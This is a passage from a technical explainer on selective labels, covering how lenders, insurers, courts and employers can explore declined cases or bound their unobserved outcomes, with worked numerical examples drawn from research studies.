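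Randomness also matters more when labels are noisy. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that every learnable problem can be learned without randomness, but sometimes with many more mistakes. Suppose a problem of the square-root kind has 10,000 cases, and even the best rule gets 100 of them wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a randomised learner makes about 100 + √10,000 = 200 mistakes, while a deterministic one makes about √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000.

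### Learning a lottery instead of a cut-off

Lenders do not usually face an adversary. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that applicants come from a fixed population and show that a bank that keeps replacing one cut-off rule with another can still get stuck with a suboptimal one.

The proof depends on a tie between two rules. Suppose the bank's current rule rejects a group that would repay often enough to be profitable. The bank compares two new rules that differ only in whether they accept this group. The bank's data contains no one from the group, so both rules have exactly the same measured profit. The bank may therefore choose the worse one, and collecting more data under the current rule won't break the tie.

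This proves only that the bank can choose badly, since luck or the form of the model might break the tie correctly. Their result about lenders who start out too strict, described earlier, allows for some luck. If each retraining has at most a 0.1% chance of leading the bank to accept a kind of applicant it used to refuse, a bank that retrains monthly has at most about a 6% chance of reaching the best rule within five years.

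In the FICO simulation described earlier, strict starting cut-offs probably failed because nearly everyone with a high score repays, so a curve fitted to those borrowers gives little information about the score at which repayment drops to the 70% the lender needs. A shortage of data does not explain the failure, since each lender had 10,000 sampled scores.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose learning the acceptance probabilities themselves. In their semi-logistic policy, each applicant gets a score z computed from the features. The bank accepts everyone with z at or above zero, and accepts the rest with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 27% at z = −1, 5% at −3 and 0.7% at −5. It then improves the policy in rounds:

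1. Use the current policy for a while and record the outcomes of accepted applicants.
2. Give each repaid loan a value of 1 − c and each default a value of −c, where c is the break-even repayment rate, and divide by the acceptance probability at the time.
3. Adjust the formula for z to raise the total value that the new policy would earn on these weighted cases.
4. Deploy the new policy and repeat.

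With c at 0.7, a repaid loan that had a 5% chance of acceptance counts for 0.3/0.05 = 6, which pushes the policy towards accepting similar people. A default with the same chance of acceptance counts for −0.7/0.05 = −14. Since every applicant has some chance of acceptance, the tie disappears, and the paper proves that such policies can come as close as desired to the best cut-off rule.

The researchers tested this on simulated data in which two separate ranges of the score were worth accepting. Repeated cut-off rules converged on the upper range and never reached the lower one, while the randomised policies reached the best single cut-off. The researchers also simulated 200 rounds of parole decisions on the Broward County data. The cut-off rule did slightly better at first, but after about 100 rounds the randomised policies were ahead, even with their losses from exploration included. For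 this experiment, the researchers treated the dataset as a complete record of the population, which it probably isn't.

An operator should monitor how steep the learned policy becomes. As the formula for z gets steeper, acceptance probabilities in the declined region approach zero, and the weights become as unstable as Stripe's did.

### Which doubtful cases to accept

The semi-logistic policy depends on how good an applicant looks but not on how much evidence supports that view. Bandit methods differ mainly in whether they use the amount of evidence. Suppose a bank breaks even at a 50% repayment rate and has lent to two segments of applicants. In one, it has made a single loan, which defaulted. In the other, it has made 300 loans, of which 200 defaulted. With the uniform prior used earlier, it estimates a repayment rate of about 33% for both.

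| Rule | Segment with 1 loan | Segment with 300 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Declines all | Declines all |
| Epsilon-greedy, at 5% | Accepts 5% | Accepts 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | Accepts all | Declines all |
| Thompson sampling | Accepts 25% | Accepts almost none |

Epsilon-greedy is the same method as flat random release, in which the bank accepts a fixed share, epsilon, of the cases the model would decline. It accepts cases at the same rate from the segment the bank already understands as from the segment it understands less well.

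Under an upper-confidence rule, the bank judges each segment by the top of its 95% interval, which is 84% for the first segment and 39% for the second. The bank therefore keeps lending to the first segment until there is clear evidence that it repays poorly, which takes at least five defaults. In the earlier example of a segment where 70% would repay, the rule cuts the chance of a permanent lock-out from 43% to about 0.4%. The drawback is that the bank also makes at least five loans in a hopeless segment, where the greedy rule would stop after two and a half on average. Theorists often let the interval widen slowly with time so that no segment stays closed forever.

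In Thompson sampling, the bank draws a repayment rate at random from the range it considers plausible and lends if the draw is above 50%. The probability that it lends therefore equals its estimate of the chance that the segment is profitable, which is 25% after one default and less than one in a million after the 300 loans.

These rules produce very different data. Under Thompson sampling, every case has some chance of acceptance, and the operator can calculate and log that probability, though it may be too small to be useful. An upper-confidence rule accepts each case with a probability of either one or zero, so inverse-probability weighting can't correct for the cases it declines. A bank that uses such a rule may still want to accept a small random sample of those cases, to have data for comparing other models and thresholds.

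A more serious problem is that if the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong for declined applicants, they will steer exploration away from where the bank needs it. In the earlier logistic regression without an intercept, the estimate for declined applicants was always 100% minus the estimate for accepted ones. The interval for declined applicants also mirrors the one for accepted applicants, so it narrows with every repaid loan even though the bank has learned nothing about the people it refuses. An upper-confidence rule based on this model would not explore.

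### PLOT

Some exploration methods for neural networks, such as NeuralUCB, calculate an uncertainty bonus from the features the network has learned. Pacchiano and colleagues warn that a network can lose its uncertainty over some features, and that a bonus added afterwards can't restore it. For example, a network might learn to ignore a feature that made no difference among accepted borrowers but would matter a lot among declined ones.

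Their alternative, Pseudo-Label Optimism or PLOT, builds the optimism into training. Roughly, it checks whether the model could believe that a declined applicant is good without contradicting what it has already seen. The procedure for each batch of applicants is as follows:

1. Train a base model on all accepted cases and their real outcomes. (PLOT accepts the whole first batch, so there is something to train on.)
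2. Score the new batch, and pick a random share of the applicants whom the base model would decline.
3. Copy the base model, add the chosen applicants to the copy's training data with the label "good", and train it further.
4. Accept the applicants in the batch whom the retrained copy predicts to be good.
5. Discard the copy and its invented labels, and add the real outcomes of the accepted applicants to the data.

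The invented label is enough to change the prediction when the bank has little evidence about similar applicants, but many real defaults outweigh it. In the segment with one default, adding an invented repayment raises the estimated probability of repayment from 1/3 to 2/4, so the bank lends again. The same addition hardly changes the estimate in the segment with 300 loans.

A bank that considers one applicant at a time and always tries the invented label now stops lending only when defaults outnumber repayments by two. The chance of a lock-out for the segment where 70% would repay falls from 3/7 (about 43%) to (3/7)², or about 18%. If only 30% of a segment would repay, the average number of loans before the bank stops lending doubles to five.

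Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT on three public datasets, where the task was to accept people who earn over $50,000, customers who respond to a bank's marketing, and images of the handwritten digit 5, respectively. Each run had 2,000 batches of 32 cases, and the algorithm received labels only for the cases it accepted. The researchers compared its losses with those of a model trained on the full data. PLOT was competitive with the greedy, epsilon-greedy and NeuralUCB methods on all three datasets and beat them on the digits. Its results also varied much less between runs than those of the greedy method and NeuralUCB. The researchers reduced epsilon-greedy's exploration to 0.1% over the run, because otherwise it performed too badly to fit on the graphs.

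PLOT was three to five times as likely to overturn the base model's refusal of a good case as of a bad one. If 20% of declined cases were good, releasing them at random would accept four bad cases for each good one, whereas a method four times as likely to release a good case as a bad one would accept equal numbers of each. Some of PLOT's advantage may come from favouring cases close to the cut-off, which are more often good. A release rate that rises near the cut-off, as Stripe's did, would also favour good cases, but the experiments did not compare PLOT with one.

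There is also a proof, but it is for a version of the algorithm in which the weight on the invented labels increases over time, while the experiments kept the weight at 1. It shows that total losses grow only logarithmically if cases are independent draws from a fixed population, the model can represent the truth, and nobody's chance of repayment is too close to break-even.

PLOT also needs a flexible model. When trained on 1,000 repaid loans, the no-intercept regression puts a declined applicant's chance of repaying at 0.5%. Adding that applicant with the label "good" and retraining raises the estimate only to 0.6%, so the bank would still refuse everyone of that kind. The formula can't raise the estimate further without lowering it for the 1,000 people who repaid.

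### Which insurance claims to investigate

For an insurer, exploring means investigating some claims that look legitimate. The simulations by Revelas and colleagues show how always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can fail, and why choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk, appears to work.

In their main simulation, each claim has two features between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of fraud are θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both coefficients equal to 1. The insurer initially believes the coefficients are about 2 and 1. Since it thinks both features raise the risk, it always investigates a claim for which both equal 1. From these claims, it can learn only the sum of the coefficients. After 1,000 investigations, it knows the sum is close to 2, but its estimates should settle near 1.5 and 0.5, the pair with that sum closest to its initial beliefs.

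That insurer correctly predicts an 88% chance of fraud for the claims it investigates. But it predicts 82% for a claim with only the first feature and 62% for a claim with only the second, when the true chance is 73% in each case. More investigations of the same kind will never correct these errors. When Revelas and colleagues instead drew claims to investigate in proportion to predicted risk, the investigated claims varied, and the estimates of both coefficients settled around their true values in 50 repeated runs.

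Besides the result on unweighted fitting described earlier, the paper proves that a selection strategy eventually finds the true coefficients if an unlimited supply of its data would determine them. It conjectures that it is enough for every combination of features to keep varying among the investigated claims. Simulations showed that the usual practice can fail and the randomised one succeeds. The paper does not test either practice on real claims, which would have required a dataset of claims investigated at random.

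The simulated insurer can also find a claim with any features at any time. A real insurer has to choose among the claims that arrived that week, and the riskiest of those will differ from week to week. This adds some variation even without random selection, so the failure is probably less severe in practice.

Drawing cases at random in proportion to their predicted risk can find less fraud than choosing the riskiest. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, of which one has a 40% predicted risk and nine have 5%. If the predictions are right, always choosing the riskiest claim finds fraud 40% of the time. The random draw picks that claim with probability 0.40/0.85, or 47%, and finds fraud only 21% of the time. Fraud is usually rare, so the many low-risk claims take up a large share of the draws. An insurer could reserve a few investigations for random draws and choose the rest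 by risk.

Revelas and colleagues also found that Thompson sampling learned high fraud rates quickly but low ones slowly. This is partly by design, since it avoids investigating claims that look legitimate. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers gave the proportional method the correct formula linking features to fraud but had Thompson sampling treat 50 groups of claims separately. Thompson sampling might have done much better with the same formula.

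### When a greedy learner is enough

Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, found that exploration with the apple-tasting conversion could use more labels than necessary in practice. The study considers tasks such as spam filtering, in which users never check the messages that the filter has removed. Unmodified margin-based learners, which try to keep cases well clear of the boundary between classes, did better than learners using the conversion, even when the class of interest was rare.

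The Perceptron, an older algorithm that learns only from its errors, could still fail badly under one-sided feedback, because every correction after a bad acceptance makes it stricter. A margin-based learner also adjusts after accepting a good case close to the boundary, which makes it more lenient towards similar cases. Its borderline acceptances therefore serve as a kind of unplanned exploration. A bank with a greedy model can test whether its training algorithm adjusts in this way by adding some good borderline outcomes to the data and seeing whether the boundary moves to accept more cases.

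In theory, a greedy learner may also succeed because the accepted cases can be varied enough to teach it about the declined ones. Suppose the log-odds of repayment rise with income and fall by a fixed amount with each missed payment. A bank accepts some people with high incomes and several missed payments, and others with low incomes and none. It can learn the effect of missed payments from the first group and the effect of income by comparing the two groups. Adding these effects gives a sound prediction for someone with a low income and several missed payments, even if the bank has never lent to such a person. If the bank initially overestimates the effect of missed payments, repayments by its richer borrowers will correct the estimate.

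Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learning works in this situation. It requires the features to vary among accepted cases wherever the cut-off is, much as in the conjecture about insurance claims, and to have the same effects in the declined region. The second condition is harder to check. If missed payments matter more for people on low incomes, the sum will be wrong, and the error may not show in the accepted loans. The first condition fails completely for a feature if a credit policy excludes everyone who has it.

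Greedy learning is therefore reasonable when the system accepts a broad range of cases, the population is stable, and evidence beyond the accepted data supports the model's form. A spam filter that lets most messages through may well meet these conditions. A bank that uses a high cut-off on a single score probably doesn't, as the FICO simulation showed. If different kinds of models disagree widely about the declined cases, the accepted cases don't vary enough to show which model is right.

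### Evidence from hiring

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared greedy and exploring algorithms on a Fortune 500 company's records of 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, received between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The label is selective because the company could not know which of the rejected applicants it would have hired had it interviewed them.

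The researchers trained a logistic regression on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an interview would end in a hire. They then ran two versions of it on 39,947 later applications, updating both after every 100 applicants. The greedy version chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other used an upper confidence bound, adding a bonus for applicants unlike the people already in its data.

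For a single yes-or-no feature, the bonus is 1.96 × |x − x̄|/√V, where x̄ is the feature's average in the training data and V is the sum of squared differences from that average. If 10 of 1,000 past interviewees had theatre degrees, x̄ is 0.01 and V is 9.9, so another theatre graduate gets a bonus of 0.62, while everyone else gets 0.006. After interviews with 90 more theatre graduates, their bonus drops to 0.19. Both theatre bonuses are large compared with a hiring probability of around 10%. The formula leaves out the noise in the outcome, which at that hiring rate makes the bonus about three times an ordinary 95% margin of error, so the algorithm explored more than its nominal confidence level suggests.

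| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Greedy algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Upper confidence bound | 27% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The greedy algorithm selected far fewer of them for interviews than the recruiters did. The exploring algorithm had no diversity target but selected far more of them than the recruiters did, because people with their combinations of features were rare in its data. Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did.

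The greedy algorithm did better when judged on hiring success alone. The firm held 2,275 interviews in the later period, so a difference of five percentage points would be about 114 fewer hires for the exploring algorithm. Li and colleagues note that greedy selection may match or beat exploration when the initial data are rich and the link between features and quality is stable. They add that results over 16 months include the early losses from exploring as well as some of its benefits. The study gives no direct evidence that the exploring algorithm would eventually overtake the greedy one at this firm, but it suggests that a company could explore heavily and still do much better than its current recruiters.

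The hiring rates for both algorithms are estimates, since neither ever chose a real interviewee. The researchers had outcomes only for applicants whom recruiters had also picked, and weighted these to represent the rest. That works if the recruiters had no useful information beyond the recorded features, which is plausible here because they saw only what applicants had submitted online. As a check, the researchers found that applicants picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient ones.

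The same gap limited what the algorithms could learn. If the exploring algorithm picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it learned from five outcomes. In live use it would have learned from all 50, so its bonuses would have shrunk sooner and it would have moved on to other kinds of applicant. The shift in who gets interviews may therefore be shorter-lived than the 24.3% suggests. Li and colleagues say that once the bonuses have faded, the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees depends on how well those applicants do.

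## Estimating declined outcomes from past decisions

Organisations that cannot experiment have to learn about declined cases from past decisions, as the hiring study did. Those decisions carry some information because similar people sometimes got different answers, for example when one loan applicant met a cautious officer and another met a generous one. What an analyst can learn depends on what they are willing to assume about why the decisions differed. Strong assumptions give a single estimate of the declined cases' outcomes, and weaker ones give a range.

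### Reweighting and the doubly robust formula

Without a lottery, nobody has logged the acceptance probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate them with an acceptance model, as in the overlap check. Inverse-probability weighting then works as before. Suppose a bank had 1,000 applicants with the same features and accepted 500, of whom 400 repaid. If the model correctly estimates the acceptance probability as 50%, each borrower counts twice and the estimated repayment rate is 80%. If the model estimates it as 40%, each borrower counts two and a half times and the estimated repayment rate is 100%.

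The doubly robust formula adds a second model, p(X), which predicts repayment and is trained on the accepted cases. Let π(X) be the estimated acceptance probability, with A for acceptance and Y for the outcome as before. Each applicant contributes

p(X) + (A/π(X)) · (Y − p(X))

and the estimate is the average contribution. A declined applicant, with A = 0, contributes just the prediction p(X). An accepted applicant also contributes a weighted correction for how far the prediction missed. Say the repayment model predicts 70%, which is too low, and the acceptance model is right. Each of the 400 people who repaid contributes 0.7 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.3, each of the 100 who defaulted contributes 0.7 − 0.7/0.5 = −0.7, and each of the 500 declined applicants contributes 0.7. The total is 520 − 70 + 350 = 800, so the estimate is 80%, the right answer.

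Either model may be wrong because the formula's error is a product. For people with given features, it equals

(true repayment rate − p) × (true acceptance probability − π)/π

which is zero if either model is correct. If both are wrong, with p at 70% and π at 40%, the error is 0.1 × 0.1/0.4, or 2.5 percentage points. The repayment model alone would be off by 10 points and reweighting alone by 20. The formula is much less forgiving when acceptances are rare. If the true acceptance probability is 10% and the model gives 2%, the same ten-point mistake in the repayment model produces an error of 40 points and an estimated repayment rate of 120%. Analysts usually fit both models on one part of the data and apply the formula to another, a precaution called cross-fitting, because a model's errors on its own training cases look smaller than they really are.

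Double robustness protects against modelling mistakes but not against missing information. In the earlier example of loan officers who didn't record their impressions, 87% of the borrowers repaid, but only 74% of all the applicants would have. Even if both of an analyst's models were exactly right, at 58% for acceptance and 87% for repayment among borrowers, the formula would still estimate that 87% of all applicants would repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* calls the cause "soft information", such as interviews, free text, documents and history that nobody logged. The formula is most credible when the choice between similar applicants depended on a written rule or a shortage of funds, and least credible when it depended on someone's judgement. The results have been weak in credit data, as the next section describes.

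### Where nobody was accepted

Both methods also need overlap. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. None of the 180,903 with a recorded credit score below 660, the lender's minimum, led to a loan.

Reweighting uses accepted borrowers to represent declined applicants who resemble them. No borrower resembles the 46% of applicants below the minimum, so a weighted average describes only the rest. The doubly robust formula produces a figure for the excluded group, but A is zero for all of them, so the correction never applies and the figure is p(X), the repayment model's extrapolation. For the earlier applicant with four missed payments, the formula would return 45% with the logistic regression or 80% with the decision tree. Mansouri needed estimates for all applicants, and acknowledged that they relied on extending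 a regression fitted to issued loans.

Analysts can easily overlook the problem because fitted acceptance models rarely output exactly zero. If the model gives everyone in the group a 0.2% chance of acceptance, overlap appears to hold, but there is no accepted case to receive the weight of 500. Counting actual acceptances, as in the audit described earlier, is safer than trusting the fitted probabilities.

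De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail under selective labels, even when all the relevant information was recorded. They propose using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst records a bad outcome for it. This is reasonable where experts who agree are nearly always right, and their agreement may be the only information available about such cases. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, the method records bad outcomes based on that belief, and the next model learns the same mistake from the data.

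### Contraction

When decision-makers rely on information that nobody records, their disagreements with one another become useful. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which compares a model with human judges even if the judges saw things the model cannot. It requires judges who draw cases from the same pool, as happens when a court assigns defendants by rota, and who differ in how many they release. With invented figures, it works as follows:

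1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge, who released 900 of 1,000 defendants. Of these, 180 failed to appear in court.
2. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. This one released 700 of 1,000, and 112 failed to appear.
3. Rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest 200, as if the model had jailed them. That leaves 700 released, the same number as for the stricter judge.
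5. Count the failures among those 700. All of them really were released, so their outcomes are on record. Suppose there are 100.

At the same release rate, the model's selection leads to 100 failures, compared with 112 for the stricter judge's. The release rates have to match because a judge who releases fewer people will have fewer failures even without any skill. Removing 200 defendants at random would have left about 140 failures, so both the stricter judge and the model chose better than chance.

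However, a comparison between two judges is noisy. The gap here is 1.2 percentage points of the caseload, with a standard error of 1.4 points. With 10,000 cases on each side, the same gap would be nearly three standard errors, so researchers usually pool judges into groups to get more cases.

Contraction also tests a lenient judge followed by a model that can only jail more people, rather than the model alone, because the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout. Suppose the model, deciding alone, would release 40 of those 100 and only 660 of the people the judge released, and that 92 of those 660 failed to appear. Its total would then be between 92 and 132 failures, depending on the 40 unknown outcomes, so it could be higher or lower than the stricter judge's 112. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* makes this criticism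 in general terms, noting that such evaluations report one failure rate from the range that the data allow.

Contraction can therefore show whether a model would be better at choosing additional people to refuse, but it provides no evidence about people even the most lenient judge refused. A bank whose most generous officer accepts 60% of applications cannot use contraction to evaluate a model that would accept 70%.

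### The New York bail results

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to the New York arrest records, after sorting judges into five groups by leniency. The additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released. If the model had picked the additional defendants, the stricter groups could have prevented as many failures to appear while jailing about half as many extra people. Jailing the same number would have prevented about three quarters more failures to appear.

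The study is better known for the larger claim that using the model to rank every defendant could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The simulation behind these figures releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. This assumes that labels are missing at random, or nearly so, an assumption that contraction does not make. The contraction results make it plausible that the judges were misjudging risk, but they don't confirm the 24.7% figure.

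Judges may also have had other aims. A judge who jails someone likely to turn up in court may be worried about violence, but that decision would be a mistake by the standard of a model trained on court appearances. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the model's selections would also have reduced other categories of crime, including violent crime, and could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

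### Decision-makers as an instrument

The two judges' caseloads can also help with the harder problem of estimating how many defendants would fail to appear if the court released all of them. Economists call the choice of judge an instrumental variable because it changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses instrumental variables to train classifiers as well as to evaluate them.

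Chen and colleagues' method requires decision-makers who differ in whom they accept. It also assumes that cases reach decision-makers as if at random, given the recorded features. If a bank sends its complicated applications to a senior officer, that officer's borrowers will differ from everyone else's in ways the data may not show. Finally, the method assumes that the choice of decision-maker affects the outcome only through the decision. Chen and colleagues treat this last assumption as automatically true, because a label only reveals an outcome that already existed. But an officer who approves a loan may also set the interest rate, and a higher rate can cause a default. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, give the equivalent example for courts, where a judge may also set probation terms or fees.

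Under these assumptions, both judges' records describe the same population. Of every 1,000 defendants the lenient judge saw, 180 were released and failed to appear, so at least 18% of the population would fail to appear if everyone were released. The upper limit is 28%, which assumes that everyone the judge jailed would also have failed to appear. The stricter judge's records give a range of 11.2% to 41.2%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 18% and 28%. With more judges, the analyst takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. A judge of middling leniency can narrow the range. If a third judge released 850 of 1,000 defendants and 200 of those released failed to appear, the lower limit would rise to 20%. If a lower limit exceeds an upper limit by more than chance would explain, at least one of the assumptions is false.

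Chen and colleagues prove that the data cannot narrow this range without further assumptions. To get a single figure, they need to assume "no unmeasured common effect modifiers", which means that among people with the same recorded features, the effect of the choice of decision-maker on a person's chance of acceptance is unrelated to that person's risk. The people on whom decision-makers disagree are then representative of the whole group. The assumption holds if the records contain everything that predicts the outcome, or if a lenient judge adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's chance of release.

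In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more people per 1,000 and had 68 more failures, a rate of 68/200, or 34%. Under the extra condition, 34% of all defendants would fail to appear. But the maximum possible is 28%, so the condition must be false here. The condition fails because both judges try to release safe defendants, so they agree about most of those and disagree mainly about riskier ones. The same will usually be true of loan officers, which makes the exact formula a poor choice for lenders. The 34% is still a useful estimate of how the additional 200 releases would turn out. A bank could use an equivalent figure for two loan officers to work out how often the strict officer's extra refusals were false declines.

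Chen and colleagues learn a classifier from ranges by minimising the worst error rate the ranges allow. With two possible outcomes, the training label for a case depends on whether the midpoint of its range is above or below 50%, and cases with ambiguous ranges count for less. For example, a range of 18% to 28% gets a weight of 0.64, while one of 30% to 60% gets 0.2. A bank that breaks even at 80% would need a different threshold.

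They tested this on 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes, hiding some of the labels according to the decisions of ten simulated officers. Those decisions depended partly on a hidden variable built from the part of repayment that the recorded features didn't predict. Reweighting did about as well as training on the labelled loans without correction. The method based on ranges did better, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on the hidden variable. It beat the exact method even when the simulated officers satisfied that method's extra condition, probably because the exact method divides by the difference between officers, which makes its estimate unstable when the difference is small. The test guaranteed the two main assumptions by assigning officers at random and letting them influence only the decision, so its results don't show how often those assumptions hold in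 practice.

### Reassigning cases and setting quotas

The effect of making decision-makers more lenient depends heavily on how a court or lender does it. If the court in the example gave the strict judge's cases to the lenient one, it would release 200 more people per 1,000 and have 68 more failures, based on the lenient judge's record. If it instead told the strict judge to release 900 people per 1,000, the result would be hard to predict from the records. Of the 300 people this judge now jails, between 68 and 168 would fail to appear if released. Nobody knows which 200 the judge would choose to release, so the failure rate among them could be anything from 0% to 84%.

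Kolesár and colleagues found the same contrast with New York bail data. For a policy of releasing everyone, random assignment and the restriction on how judges affect outcomes were enough to give an informative range, which suggested that the additional defendants would have a higher misconduct rate than those whom judges already release. They then considered a quota that makes the strictest 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Under this quota, the data placed no limit on misconduct among the additional defendants, because the stricter judges might choose only people whom no judge had ever released.

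The researchers narrowed that range by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree about the same person. They took the limit from a study of judicial panels, in which several judges rule on one case, and the resulting range was narrow enough to be informative. A bank could do something similar by having two officers independently assess a sample of applications. This takes some of the officers' time but requires no additional loans.

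In a second application, to prosecutors in Massachusetts, Kolesár and colleagues estimated that reassigning minor cases to the prosecutors most willing to drop them would reduce later crime. They could conclude that a quota would also reduce it only by assuming implausibly high agreement between prosecutors, or by also assuming a limit on how much the effect of prosecution varies from person to person.

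Studies of this kind traditionally assume that every more lenient judge would also release anyone a strict judge releases. Statistical tests and evidence from panels often contradict this. Kolesár and colleagues prove that the assumption doesn't narrow the range when the outcome after one of the decisions is already known. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, and a refused applicant cannot default, so an analyst working on bail or lending usually doesn't need the assumption.

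### Ranges from a single decision-maker

A fully automatic system, or a bank whose officers all follow the same policy, has no disagreements to exploit. The analyst can still calculate a worst-case range, as in the audit by score band. Suppose the bank accepted 60% of a group of applicants with identical features, and 10% of those borrowers defaulted. The default rate for the whole group would be 6% if none of the declined applicants would have defaulted and 46% if all of them would have, which is usually too wide a range to act on.

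A sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how much declined cases can differ from accepted ones. The earlier audit set that limit in percentage points, but Mansouri states it in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of default can differ between accepted and declined people with the same features. The borrowers' odds of default are 10 to 90, or 1/9. If Γ is 2, the declined applicants' odds lie between 1/18 and 2/9, or default rates of 5.3% and 18.2%. Adding 40% of each rate to the borrowers' 6 points gives a range of 8.1% to 13.3% for the whole group.

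| Largest odds factor, Γ | Default rate, declined applicants | Default rate, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.3–18.2% | 8.1–13.3% |
| 5 | 2.2–35.7% | 6.9–20.3% |
| 10 | 1.1–52.6% | 6.4–27.1% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 6–46% |

More data of the same kind will not narrow these ranges. In one of Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the reported interval from 0.61 to 0.15, but the part due to hidden labels stayed at 0.095.

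Often the most useful number is the value of Γ at which a decision would change. If the bank breaks even at a default rate of 20%, lending to the declined applicants is worthwhile as long as Γ is no more than 2.25. The bank can then discuss whether its officers were good enough at spotting bad risks for Γ to be higher than that. *Robust Design and Evaluation* calls this threshold the breakdown level and illustrates it with loan applications to an Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded information suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The paper calculates how much unrecorded information would remove the difference. It also found that changing the assumed limit substantially changed which applicants a model classed as risky.

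The same paper explains why the limit should apply to outcomes rather than to how people made decisions, where many older methods place it. An analyst may roughly understand the bank's reasoning but have little idea why some approved applicants turned the loan down.

### Defending the limit

A range is only as credible as its value of Γ. Mansouri suggests asking experts for a range of probabilities, since few people have intuitions about odds. Suppose experienced officers agree that where 10% of borrowers default, between 5% and 20% of similar declined applicants would. The odds at 20% are 2.25 times those at 10%, and the odds at 10% are 2.11 times those at 5%, so Γ must be at least 2.25. The bank should choose Γ before anyone calculates the results, because an analyst who tries several values and reports the most convenient one has not shown anything.

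A random sample of declined cases gives much better evidence. If 45 of 300 randomly accepted applicants default, the 95% interval for the declined group runs from about 11% to 20%, which supports a Γ of about 2.2 if the borrowers' 10% default rate is known precisely. An organisation that cannot experiment will not have such a sample for loans, but in other settings it may be able to audit labels that exist and are merely hidden. The sample has to be random, because an audit of the most suspicious declined cases provides little information about the others. It also supports the limit only for groups as broad as those sampled, so even if a Γ of 2.2 holds for declined applicants overall, the difference could be much larger among, say, the self-employed.

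The earlier worked examples suggest that a factor of 2 is often too low when people made the decisions. When loan officers lent to 580 of 1,000 applicants, the declined applicants' odds of default were 5.4 times the borrowers'. In the electrocardiogram simulation, among patients with the most reassuring trace, the odds of hidden disease were about 28 times as high for those who were tested as for those who were not.

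Assuming too small a value of Γ can be worse than assuming none, because it gives a narrow range that excludes the true risk. Mansouri tested this on 53,367 LendingClub loans with known outcomes, hiding about 55% of the labels in 20 different ways. Whether a label was hidden depended on the loan's outcome, with a true Γ of 3. When the analysis assumed any tested value below 2, the estimated range for a model's risk never contained the true risk. When it assumed the true value of 3, the range contained the true risk in 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, and in 19 or 20 after allowing for sampling error.

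Knowing the direction of the difference helps as much as knowing its size. Kolesár and colleagues suggest assuming that the defendants whom judges already release are less risky than those they would release under pressure. The same reasoning applies to a bank if its officers were at least somewhat competent. The declined applicants in the example then default at 10% or more, and a Γ of 2 gives a range of 10% to 13.3% for the whole group. The bank can't make this assumption if it suspects its officers of prejudice, because they may have refused people who were better risks than their borrowers.

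### Choosing which hidden labels to recover

Mansouri's main subject is tail risk, meaning the average loss among a model's worst predictions, such as the worst 5%. Hidden labels matter even more here than for average performance, because the unlabelled cases may include the largest errors. Suppose only 25% of cases have labels, split evenly between 0 and 1, and compare a model that always predicts 0 with one that always predicts 1. Each is wrong on half the labelled cases. If every hidden label is 0, the first model has an average error of 0.25 over its worst half of all cases, while the second has an average error of 1. If every hidden label is 1, these figures are reversed.

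Where labels are hidden but still exist, an organisation can pay to recover some of them. A hospital may not know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere, for instance, but can link its records with those of other hospitals. Mansouri derives which labels to recover first. Per unit of cost, the value of a label is proportional to

(width of the allowed range for the outcome's probability) × (difference the outcome would make to the excess loss)

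where excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds a cut-off that marks the tail. Take squared error as the loss, with a cut-off of 0.5 and a Γ of 3. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whichever way the case turned out, so recovering the label is worth nothing for this purpose. A prediction of 0.05 has almost no loss if the outcome is 0 and a loss of 0.90 if it is 1. If similar labelled cases have a 5% rate, the hidden rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 13.6%, and the value is 0.119 × 0.40, or about 0.05. This is almost the reverse of the usual advice to collect labels where the model is least certain.

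On the LendingClub loans with hidden labels, recovering about 16% of them reduced the ambiguity about a fixed model's tail risk as follows:

| How the labels were chosen | Median ambiguity removed |
|---|---|
| Mansouri's rule | 61% |
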